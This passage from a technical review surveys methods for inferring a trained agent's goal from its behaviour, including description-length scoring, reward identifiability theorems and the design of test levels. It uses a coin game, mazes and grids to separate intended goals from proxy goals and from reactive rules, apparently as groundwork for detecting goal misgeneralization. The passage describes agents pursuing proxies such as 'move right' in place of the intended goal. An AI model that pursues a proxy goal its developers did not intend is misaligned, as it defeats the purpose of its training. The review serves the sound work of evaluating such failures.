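A more recent result may seem to avoid the problem. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) considers a system, the regulator, that acts on a world while an observer records some output of that world. The observer compares the shortest description of the output with the regulator on and off. If switching the regulator on shortens the description by Δ bits, the regulator probably shares information with the world. More precisely, the posterior probability of any particular world and regulator that share M bits is at most a constant times 2^(M−Δ). Ruffini adds that the regulator behaves as if it were maximising Δ, and infers an objective and a planner from this.

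The objective is the same for every regulator, so it doesn't distinguish one goal from another. Suppose wind blows an idle agent around in each of 100 levels, and the agent touches the coin in about half of them, in no pattern. A record of whether it touched the coin takes about 100 bits. An agent that always reaches the coin produces 100 ones, and an agent that always avoids it produces 100 zeros. Both strings have very short descriptions, so both agents shorten the record by nearly 100 bits, and the measure doesn't separate wanting the coin from wanting to avoid it. This is the same ambiguity as in Proposition 8.

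Δ also depends on what the observer records. Recording the agent's distance from the wall would give a different value, and the theorem doesn't determine which record reflects the agent's goal. Ruffini's planner is only the rule that maps the regulator's history to its next action, and he calls the existence of such a rule tautological. He describes the result as a representation, not a claim about mechanism, and refers readers who want a specific objective to methods such as inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore still applies, and the theorem's more substantial claim is about what the regulator knows.

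### Fixing the planner

The remaining option is to choose the planner by assumption. Suppose every goal has to use a planner that takes a best action except for errors at a rate below one half. These are the description lengths for the 120 choices, leaving out fixed wording:

| Reward | Hypothesis cost | Residual cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 6 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| zero for everything | 0 | 120 | 120 |
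| reward for each action the agent took | 48.7 | 5.9 | 54.6 |
| penalty for each action the agent took | 48.7 | 126.9 | 175.6 |

The indifferent and anti-greedy pairs no longer work. With a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so every choice takes a full bit. With a penalty for whatever the agent did, every choice is an error. The greedy pair's reward can still be used, but its description is now 6.9 bits longer than that of "move right", because it lists the exceptions and also needs bits to account for a planner that could have made errors.

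That reward can still win when the agent's errors follow a pattern. The conditional goal that beat "reach the coin" under a planner with full sight was in effect a compact reward for doing whatever the short-sighted agent does. Assuming the wrong planner can therefore favor a mild version of the greedy pair.

We can't check the assumption from behaviour, because any rival goal can be paired with another planner that fits the same policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal under strong assumptions, which include treating goal-directedness as optimal utility maximisation. Some researchers instead fit parts of the planner on tasks where they know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2017 study that used the knowledge that hitting obstacles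 is undesirable to estimate a person's expertise in a driving task. Applying this method to trained networks raises the problem noted earlier, that knowing the reward used in training doesn't establish what goal the network has.

The same difficulty arises when we want to learn an agent's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour doesn't identify preferences and beliefs together without further restrictions. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent has correct beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and infer the preferences. In some settings they can fix the reward instead, for example at 1 for a server who wins the game and 0 otherwise, and infer the beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an exact result of this kind. If an analyst knows the agent's utility and the agent responds optimally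 to every change in its environment, its behaviour reveals the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects that utility.

Evidence from inside the agent could help choose between planners. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls a bet against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both versions of Alice plan sensibly. We could tell from her algorithm which estimate she used if we knew what its variables stood for. Researchers have a trained network's weights but no labels for its internal quantities, so they would first have to find out what those quantities mean.

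### What remains once the planner is fixed

Even the right planner leaves some rewards that behaviour can't tell apart. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result for an agent with a known discount factor that follows what the previous section called the maximum causal entropy planner. If the analyst also knows how actions change the world, unlimited data determine the reward only up to the cancelling terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). One member of this family is a soft version of the greedy pair's reward. With the weight on entropy set to 1, the planner's own equations give

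log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the total that the agent can expect from situation s onward, including its bonus for entropy, E is the average over possible next situations, and the logarithm is natural. The left side is a reward for doing what the agent usually does. The right side is the agent's real reward plus cancelling terms, with V in place of Φ. The two rewards therefore predict the same behaviour as long as actions have the same effects.

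The remaining ambiguity is worse for some planners. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that discount future rewards by a factor that changes from step to step, as people often do. They show that the behaviour of such agents doesn't, in general, contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This matters less for a network if training with a constant discount factor leads it to plan with one, but we can't assume it does.

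Errors can also make a goal easier to infer if the analyst knows how the agent errs. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared simulated agents in a small grid with a hole and two sources of reward. In one case, the rational agent always took a detour around the hole toward the larger reward, so its route didn't show whether the smaller one was worth anything. A short-sighted agent went for the smaller reward whenever its value wasn't zero. For all but one of the types of irrationality tested, some settings led to better inference than rational behaviour did.

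Observing more behaviour of the same kind can't remove the cancelling terms, but observing the agent where its actions have different effects can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 proof that an agent's behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies its reward up to a constant. The result still depends on assuming the right planner.

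## Choosing test environments in which the rivals disagree

With a fixed planner and error rate, the total for goal G exceeds the total for goal H by

L(G) − L(H) + Σₜ log₂ [P(aₜ|sₜ,H) / P(aₜ|sₜ,G)]

where aₜ is the action the agent took in situation sₜ. Where both goals give every action the same probability, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a million such choices leave the gap at L(G) − L(H).

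If the code averages over error rates, a choice that both goals predict can still affect the comparison once the goals have disagreed elsewhere. After the 120 choices in the worked example, one more move to the right in a training level widens the gap between "move right" and "reach the coin" by 0.2 bits. The extra move is further evidence that the agent is competent, so its 18 moves away from the coin are less plausible as mistakes. But the analyst first needs a *separating environment*, a test situation in which the two goals predict different actions.

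### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of ambiguity about an agent's reward. One is *representational* ambiguity, which arises because the same incentives can be written in different ways, such as by rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them. Adding a constant doesn't change behaviour here, unlike in the coin game, because the environments have no end. Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment only if they become identical when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are therefore the same goal in different units.

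They also count the constant reward as representational, because it makes every policy optimal and so no experiment can contradict it. The two-part score can still reject this reward, as it rejected the indifferent pair's reward of zero.

*Experimental* ambiguity remains when two goals would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed so far. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen the trip. A maze with different walls shows that it values y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows how much it values y relative to x.

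If the experimenter can make actions lead anywhere, a few environments are enough. Amin and Singh first pair up the squares and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Repeating this with the winners finds the best square, and a similar procedure finds the worst. Each remaining square is then compared with a gamble between the best and the worst, and a binary search finds the odds at which the agent is indifferent. For 64 squares and a precision of 1 per cent, this takes about 6 + 6 + 7 = 19 environments. The method assumes that the agent never errs. It also can't be used in the coin game, because an analyst there can move walls and coins but can't make a button teleport the agent.

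### What the identifiability theorems require

Later work examines which realistic sets of environments determine a reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent follows the maximum causal entropy planner and that the analyst knows its whole policy. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. In a corridor of 20 cells with two actions, that leaves 20 of the reward's 40 numbers free.

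A second environment with the same reward can fix the rest, up to a constant, if the pair is *value-distinguishing*. To check this, consider functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where the tilde marks the second environment. The pair is value-distinguishing if at least one of the two functions must then be constant. In the terms of *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if adding cancelling terms in each environment can make the two rewards identical. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under two discount factors can also be enough, but an analyst can't simply give a finished network a new discount factor.

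Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned this condition into a practical check in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The analyst stacks the transition matrices of both environments into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, which is 39 for the corridor.

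Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward if some variable changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Suppose the sky in a game changes colour by itself and the agent can't affect how long it plays. A reward for blue skies would never alter its behaviour. An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need the full reward, and they give a weaker condition for that case.

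The layout of an environment affects how much can be learned there about an agent's reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features but different layouts. The first grid leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards, so a reward learned only there may fail in the second, while a reward learned in the second works in both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, besides the cancelling terms, a single environment with a fixed distribution of starting points does not determine the reward in situations the agent never reaches.

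Comparing two written goals requires much less than these theorems do, because one situation in which the goals predict different behavior is enough to start separating them. The theorems matter when the analyst wants to rule out rewards that nobody has written down.

### How much evidence one choice gives

Suppose an agent has two possible actions and pursues goal G with error rate ε. In a separating environment, G gives the agent's usual action a probability of 1 − ε and the rival goal gives it ε. Each time the agent takes that action, G gains log₂((1 − ε)/ε) bits on its rival. Each time the agent errs, G loses the same amount. The expected gain per choice is therefore

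(1 − ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε) − ε log₂((1 − ε)/ε) = (1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε)

| Error rate | Expected bits per separating choice | Choices needed to outweigh 20 bits, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 0 | never |

At an error rate of 0.05, about six choices outweigh a 20-bit difference between the hypotheses' description lengths. The choices must be independent, so they should come from separate episodes. One error among the six would reduce the gain to 17 bits, which is too little, and the chance of at least one error is about 26 per cent. With a seventh choice, the gain exceeds 20 bits even after one error, which raises the chance of success from 74 to 96 per cent.

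Choices for which both goals predict the same action lower the average evidence per choice. If the goals predict different actions in only one choice in a hundred, the average gain at an error rate of 0.05 falls to 0.038 bits per choice, and overcoming 20 bits takes about 520 choices. The goals would have nearly the same accuracy over the whole record, with the true goal predicting 95.0 per cent of the actions and the false one 94.1 per cent. Even a level designed as a test may contain many choices for which both goals predict the same action, because an agent has to jump over an enemy whether it wants the coin or the right-hand end.

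### Four changes to the coin game

The table below includes a third rival, "go to the wall", because the coin always lay beside a wall in training. The last two columns give the expected evidence per choice, in bits, if the agent pursues "move right" with an error rate of 0.05.

| Change | Reach the coin | Move right | Go to the wall | Evidence against "reach the coin" | Evidence against "go to the wall" |
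|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | right | right | right | 0 | 0 |
| coin behind the agent | left | right | right | 3.8 | 0 |
| coin removed | no preference | right | right | 0.7 | 0 |
| level mirrored | left | right | left | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| coin removed, wall passable, agent at the wall | no preference | pass through | stay | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Placing the coin behind the agent can't distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall", no matter how often the analyst repeats the test. Mirroring the level distinguishes "move right" from both rivals, but an agent that goes left may want either the coin or the wall.

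Removing the coin gives weaker evidence because "reach the coin" then assigns each action a probability of one half. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, which is true of a level without a coin. The definition is about training, and such a level can't teach an agent that running right is wrong. It can still provide evidence about a trained agent's goal, because a consistent run to the right is more probable under "move right" than under "reach the coin". But an agent with no preference may also go right out of habit, so this evidence deserves less trust than evidence from a level where the goals directly conflict.

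### Lost ability and unseen coins

An agent that misses the coin in a changed level may want it but be unable to play well there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues check for this before attributing a failure to the wrong goal. They trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" was the proxy goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralization when the mouse still earns high reward on levels where the two goals agree and also scores highly by the proxy goal on levels where they conflict. An agent that had stopped playing well would not score highly by the proxy goal on those conflicting levels.

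Passing both checks shows that the mouse can still reach the corner, but not that it could have reached the cheese. The level described earlier, in which the agent has to jump left to make progress toward either goal, directly tests the skill that may be missing.

The analyst can also add control levels, which contain the same kind of change but where both goals still predict the same actions. If the coin is in the middle of the level, ahead of the agent, then "reach the coin" and "move right" both predict "right" until the agent gets there. Suppose the error rate rises from 5 to 40 per cent on these levels. By the formula above, each separating choice then gives only 0.12 bits of evidence. An analyst who kept using the training rate of 5 per cent would expect about 0.85 bits from each choice, overstating the evidence sevenfold.

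A lack of ability can also make an agent look as if it has a different goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets, and points out that judging whether a target is reachable is itself an ability. An agent that wrongly judges a coin to be out of reach may competently pursue something else instead.

Perception causes a similar problem. In training, the coin always appeared beside a wall, so the network may have learned to recognise the combination rather than the coin alone. To test this, the analyst could build a level with a wall at each end, start the agent in the middle and put the coin beside the left-hand wall. If the agent goes left here but ignores isolated coins, it probably recognises a coin only when it is beside a wall. If it ignores the coin in both places, its behaviour doesn't show whether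 it fails to recognise the coin or has a different goal.

### Undefined and unlisted goals

Some tests put the agent in situations where a goal has no clear meaning. "Reach the coin" doesn't settle what to do when there are two coins, or when the coin lies behind glass. Removing the coin is also less simple than the table suggests, because if the screen shows only part of the level, an agent that wants a coin might search to the right, where it has always found one. "Reach the coin" would then predict the same moves as "move right", and the test would provide no evidence. The analyst should write down each goal's prediction before running the agent, and drop the test if a goal doesn't yield one. Otherwise, the analyst could easily choose whichever reading of the goal fits the result.

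A goal that nobody listed can agree with the winner on every test. Suppose the game draws a sun at the right-hand edge of the sky, and mirroring the level leaves the sky unchanged. "Move toward the sun" then predicts the same actions as "move right" in every row of the table, so encoding the agent's actions takes the same number of bits given either goal. Moving the sun would reveal the difference, but repeating the four tests would not. An analyst can look for such cases by listing what stayed constant across the tests and changing it.

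### Running the agent and predicting what it would do

An agent's *counterfactual behaviour* is what it would have done in a different situation, for example if the coin had been on the left. An analyst can often observe this in a trained network by restarting the same level with the coin moved and running the network again. The result is an action the agent actually took, so the score should include the number of bits needed to encode it.

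Choices simulated from a fitted goal and planner add no evidence for that goal, because the simulation is based on it. Suppose an analyst sees only training levels, selects "move right" because it is 4 bits shorter than "reach the coin", and uses it to simulate 20 choices with the coin behind the agent. Scoring both goals on these choices would add an expected 76 bits to the lead of "move right", although nobody has observed the agent in those levels.

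Economists often have to predict a policy's effects without an experiment. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to past decisions may fail under a new policy. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effect depends on investors' preferences for trading. Nobody can test the same investors under identical conditions with and without the tax. Someone deciding whether to deploy a network also has to predict its behaviour in situations they can't reproduce, but they can at least test the prediction in related situations.

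If the network has a memory, moving the coin halfway through a rerun leaves the coin's old position in that memory, a situation that may not occur in training or in use. Moving the coin before the rerun starts avoids this.

### Reporting scores by environment

With a fixed error rate, the residual gap is a sum over choices, so the analyst can report it separately for each kind of level. In the worked example, the gap at an error rate of 5 per cent is 68 bits in favour of "move right". The 18 choices with a distant coin contribute 76.5 bits, and the 2 with a coin within two cells contribute −8.5. The agent turned back both times the coin was near, which can't be seen from the total. Two choices are weak evidence, but they give the analyst a reason to test more levels with a nearby coin.

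Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their results in a similar way. They keep the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed, place the cheese in 122 different positions, and colour each position by the average reward the mouse earned. An analyst could draw the same map with the gap in bits, along with the number of episodes and separating choices behind each value. If the code averages over error rates, the gap no longer divides exactly into a contribution from each choice, because all the choices share one unknown rate. The analyst can calculate the breakdown using the rate fitted on the training levels.

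### Choosing the next test

A good next test is one whose result the analyst can't predict but would be able to predict if they knew the goal. The expected information from one choice is

H(A) − Σ_G P(G) · H(A|G)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent's action when the goal is uncertain, and H(A|G) is its entropy if the goal is G. These are the values for the four changes, first with all three goals equally likely and then after the agent has gone right once with the coin behind it:

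| Test | Expected bits at the start | Expected bits after one move to the right |
|---|---|---|
| coin behind the agent | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| coin removed | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| level mirrored | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| coin removed, wall passable, agent at the wall | 0.48 | 0.70 |

After a single result, the first test is nearly useless, and the mirrored level and the passable wall become more useful. The analyst can reasonably start with equal weights on the hypotheses when choosing tests, even if the final score includes their description lengths. Otherwise, the wording of the goals would influence which tests the analyst runs.

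Choosing tests in this way doesn't bias the score as long as each choice depends only on the record so far, because the situations then have the same description length under every goal. The analyst can also stop once the gap between the scores is large enough. With a fixed and correct planner, the chance that a false goal's residual is ever at least 10 bits shorter than the true goal's is at most 1 in 1,024, however long the record.

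Amin and Singh use a related rule when the experimenter can choose only from a fixed set of environments. They pick the environment that would eliminate the largest volume of possible reward functions in the worst case. In 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1, the best estimate from any single maze they tried was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which acting on current beliefs about the goal is expected to lose the most reward compared with knowing the true goal. This favours disagreements that could lose a lot of reward over those that only leave the analyst uncertain. In one experiment, an expert had to reach any of three goal squares while avoiding lava. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes chosen this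 way, the method located all three squares. Repeating a single maze revealed only the nearest square, and randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all three.

The results on continuous control tasks were less consistent. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, rewards learned from chosen environments scored 71 in unseen versions of a maze, while those learned from randomly selected environments scored 53. For two of the three simulated robots, random selection did about as well.

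In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a method that first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information. They prove that the loss from using the inferred reward in those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a set of 100 random mazes, choosing actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. Active choice had no advantage when all the environments revealed the same information.

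Kleine Buening and colleagues write that mazes in which the expert can't reach any goal provide no information, but the method of Villin and colleagues often selected them. In an open maze with every goal blocked off, the expert moves at random, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is worth more than the others. This result is informative only if the analyst trusts the planner's prediction that an agent with nothing to gain moves at random, since a trained network might run to the right out of habit.

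Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on active choice. If a new environment depends on some part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, the analyst can reduce the resulting error only by widening the set of environments, not by collecting more demonstrations.

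## Simulated agents: goals compared with reactive rules

Every hypothesis so far has included a goal, even if it was just a zero reward. But an agent that always goes right may have no goal, and may just press "right" whatever is on the screen. In the simplified coin game, the goal "move right" and the reflex "press right" predict the same choice in all 120 recorded situations, so more levels of that kind can't distinguish them. A level where the route to the right begins with a jump to the left can distinguish them, because an agent with the goal makes the jump, while one with only the reflex stays stuck against a wall.

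To compare goals with reactive rules, the analyst needs some hypotheses without goals. Orseau and colleagues call these hypotheses *devices*, and each one describes a system as a direct mapping from inputs to actions.

### Patterns and exceptions

The comparison builds on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses description length to determine when such an account describes something real. A picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If it shows five black bars with some dots wrong, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the wrong dots. On this view, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

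This is a two-part code, with bars in place of a goal. Its length depends on how the sender lists the exceptions. Naming one dot by its number takes about 10 bits, so if a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming them all takes 2,250 bits, far more than the picture itself. The error code from the worked example needs only about 735 bits, so even these very noisy bars count as a pattern.

Dennett imagines two observers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and expects fewer. Both make money, and Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right, since the choice depends on how much errors cost and how hard each pattern is to calculate. The two-part score would rank them. If Jones's pattern missed a quarter of 900 dots and Brown's missed 5 per cent, Brown's total would be lower as long as his pattern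 took fewer than about 470 extra bits to state. But the score ignores the effort of calculation, which was part of the case for Jones's pattern.

Dennett also argues that two accounts of the same person could be equally compact and reliable in the long run and still disagree about a crucial action. Two goals with similar total description lengths could disagree in the same way. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a test that depends less on the observer and measures how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program should be able to interpret it that way.

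Describing a system by its goal can be useful even when its mechanism is fully known. Dennett describes a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one exact rule. Applying the rule to trillions of cells predicts the computer's next chess move perfectly. Predicting the move by asking what a good player would do is more likely to be wrong, but it requires only the position on the board. "Agent" and "device" are therefore two ways of describing the same system, and they can be compared by how well each works.

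Orseau and colleagues borrow two simpler examples from Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

### Four goals and a table of reactions

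Orseau and colleagues tested the comparison in their balloon grid, with the four equally weighted balloons as the goals. Each device is a table of reactions that lists a move for every combination of the cell in front of the system (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and the system's last move. There are 6 × 4 = 24 such contexts, and each move takes 2 bits, so a complete table takes 48 bits.

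Stating the complete table first would put devices at a disadvantage in a short record. A plain list of 25 moves takes 50 bits, while a 48-bit table and the marks for a record without exceptions take 52.7. Orseau and colleagues instead average over all possible reaction probabilities in each context, so a context that the system never meets adds nothing. Each context starts with a probability of 1/4 for every move. After n identical reactions in that context, the same reaction has a probability of

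(n + 1) / (n + 4)

The first reaction takes 2 bits to encode, the second 1.3 and the sixth 0.6, for a total of 6.4 bits over six visits to the same context. A system that turns right at every step on open ground meets only four contexts, so encoding 25 of its moves takes about 26 bits.

The code for the agent hypothesis averages over the four goals and over error rates, as in the worked example. Averaging over the goals makes the code at most 2 bits longer than the code for the best single goal. Agents and devices have equal prior probability, so the difference between their code lengths gives the odds directly.

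### Six results

Orseau and colleagues chose the system's routes themselves. The last column converts the difference in code length from nats into bits:

| Route | Devices (nats) | Goals (nats) | Lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | devices, 28.1 |
| direct path to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | goals, 9.9 |
| poor path to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | goals, 16.6 |
| random walk of 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | devices, 3.6 |
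| change of target, one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | devices, 39.9 |
| change of target, switching allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | goals, 49.3 |

For the circling system, the goals do worse than a plain list, which takes 34.7 nats. The direct path favours goals by odds of about 940 to 1. This lead is modest for such purposeful movement because a table that mostly continues in the same direction also predicts much of a direct path.

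The poor path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, yet it gave stronger evidence for a goal than the direct path. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps. The lead therefore measures the evidence that the system has a goal, not how well it pursues that goal.

For the random walk, devices have a posterior probability of 92 per cent, but a plain list of the 100 moves takes 138.6 nats, less than either code. By Wallace and Georgeff's test, neither devices nor goals explain the walk, so the 92 per cent means only that devices were the better of two bad explanations. An analyst could avoid misreading it as support for devices by adding a third hypothesis, that every move is random, which would score 4.3 bits better than devices.

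Another system turned whenever it faced a wall. Describing its moves took 20.1 nats with devices and 45.6 with goals. The paper also gives the gap as 17.2 nats, which doesn't match these figures, but either gap clearly favours devices. Orseau and colleagues note that an observer might say the system wants to avoid walls, but they think the simple rule "turn right at a wall" removes that impression. However, "avoid walls" wasn't among the four goals tested, so the result shows only that reactive rules predict the moves better than a desire for balloons does.

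### Changing goals along the way

The last two rows of the table are for the system described earlier that turned from one balloon to another. Allowing its goal to switch reversed the result. The posterior over goals changes along the route. Once the system turns away from its first target, that balloon becomes improbable, but the others remain possible. Its second target, the green balloon, becomes nearly certain only after the system passes the entrance to the middle corridor.

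Choosing the switching version after seeing the route would be suspicious. An analyst can avoid this by giving the fixed-goal and switching versions equal weight in advance, which adds at most 1 bit to the description length. Each switch also adds bits, as in the worked example, so switching can't explain every route.

The comparison is still unfair because the goals could switch but the reaction tables couldn't. A device might follow one table for a while and then another, for instance if a part failed. A fair test would let both switch, which might reduce the lead of 49 bits.

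### A test for goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the test environment but its routes there are, on average, more probable under the mixture of goals than under the mixture of devices. They include the second condition to exclude policies that have simply stopped working.

They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, with scripted routes instead of a trained network. They fixed one starting cell and one target cell, called the old cell here, and drew a new random start and a new random cell for each route. According to the paper's appendix, they then generated four types of route:

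| Type | Route | Actual target | Goals | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as in training | shortest path from the random start to the old cell | old cell | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| goal misgeneralization | shortest path from the random start to the old cell | random cell | 14.1 | 30 |
| lost ability | 50 random moves from the random start, unless it meets the path from the fixed start to the old cell, which it then follows | old cell | 72 | 69 |
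| robust | shortest path from the random start to the target | random cell | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but it follows the method of Orseau and colleagues, so the figures are probably in nats. The mixture of goals gives the shorter code for every type except lost ability, as the definition requires.

The code lengths differ by about 8 or 9 units between the first two rows, although the appendix describes the same movements for both and only the actual target differs. The paper doesn't explain this. When the target is on the old cell, two entries in the list of goals may predict the same moves, but that would shorten the code by at most 0.7 nats. A more likely explanation is that the first row comes from a single, shorter route, since the main text describes training with a fixed start as well as a fixed goal. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion,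 because goals lead by 15.1 in one row and 15.9 in the other.

The lost-ability result needs the same caution as the random-walk result, because a plain list of the 50 moves takes 69.3 nats, about as much as the devices' code. The low probability of an agent (0.067) is good evidence against the listed goals, but it doesn't mean that a reaction table predicts the behaviour well.

### Finding out which goal

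In the comparison, the misgeneralizing and robust routes have the same probability of coming from an agent, 0.9999. The misgeneralizing policy's low reward shows that it doesn't reach the actual target, but identifying where it is trying to go requires the posterior over goals. Langosco and colleagues define this posterior, but for the grid they report only the totals for goals and devices.

The list of candidate goals contains every accessible cell as a fixed destination, plus the actual target, wherever it is. Each entry has equal weight. If all 400 cells were accessible, "go to the old cell" and "go to the target" would each take log₂ 401, or about 8.6, bits to encode. When the target is on the old cell, as in training, both goals also predict the same moves, so they remain equally likely however many training routes the analyst records.

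A single route after the target has moved can distinguish "go to the old cell" from "go to the target". Suppose the system takes 20 steps to the old cell, each the only best move toward it, and 10 of those steps are wrong for the new target. Under "go to the old cell", there are no errors and the moves take 4.4 bits to describe. Under "go to the target", marking the 10 errors takes 21.9 bits, and specifying the wrong move made each time takes another 15.8. "Go to the old cell" is ahead by 33.3 bits, all from describing the behaviour.

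The even odds before the shift depend on using a flat list. A language with a word for the target but only coordinates for cells would describe "go to the target" more briefly and so favor it from the start. On a robust system's routes, the target hypothesis would soon be favored with either encoding, because no fixed cell predicts where the system goes when the target keeps moving.

### Scoring whole policies

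Xu and Rivera compare complete policies instead of recorded moves. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

G(π) = P(π | random goal) / P(π | random actions)

The numerator is the measure described earlier, based on near-optimal policies for random reward functions. The denominator is based on choosing an action at random in every situation. The base-2 logarithm of G is the number of bits that a code based on random goals saves compared with a plain table of actions. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the plain table takes 20 bits, so the saving can't exceed 20.

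The numerator is hard to compute directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to distinguish policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a random goal, then G = p/(1 − p). For example, p = 0.99 gives G = 99, or 6.6 bits.

This ratio can't distinguish a goal from a reflex, because its denominator doesn't account for how simple a policy is. "Always press right" is as improbable under random actions as any policy without a pattern. If it is also optimal for many reward functions, it counts as highly goal-directed even though a very short rule describes it. Xu and Rivera say that random actions only roughly approximate the device mixture, and that Orseau and colleagues' definition seems more elegant.

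Xu and Rivera's first experiment used 10,000 small random worlds in which the agent could stay put in every situation. The classifier's most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put. Policies made for a goal stayed put less often and kept more situations within reach. The clues were weaker in worlds with randomly generated transition probabilities. There, 10,000 random reward functions led to almost as many different optimal policies, so these were hard to distinguish from random policies. The classifier also couldn't reliably tell whether a policy came from a reward concentrated in a few places or spread over many.

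In a larger game, a simulated taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on concentrated rewards and 50 on spread-out ones, and a neural network learned to tell the two groups apart. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in ordinary taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the network's ratings, but they stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera call the taxi results inconclusive. The unchanged ratings are a good reason to doubt that the network had learned to recognise goal pursuit.

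Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on maths problems, with a training signal from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, from ten tokens, or from all of them. A classifier trained on the internal activations of models fine-tuned on one dataset correctly ordered the models fine-tuned on another by the density of their training signal. This shows that the density detectably affects the network, but not that models with a sparser signal pursue goals. Xu and Rivera say that the classifier may be picking up features of fine-tuning in general.

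### What the grid tests leave out

The experimenters scripted the routes in the grid tests, so the tests check whether the formulas give sensible answers for cases they had already labelled. Orseau and colleagues didn't check their classifications against human judgments, though they suggest doing so. A trained network may not fit just one label, for example if it plans in familiar places and reacts by habit elsewhere.

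The grids were also small enough to compute the best move from every cell for every goal. Langosco and colleagues say that this calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. They add that the division into agents and devices doesn't suit every system, such as one made of several agents.

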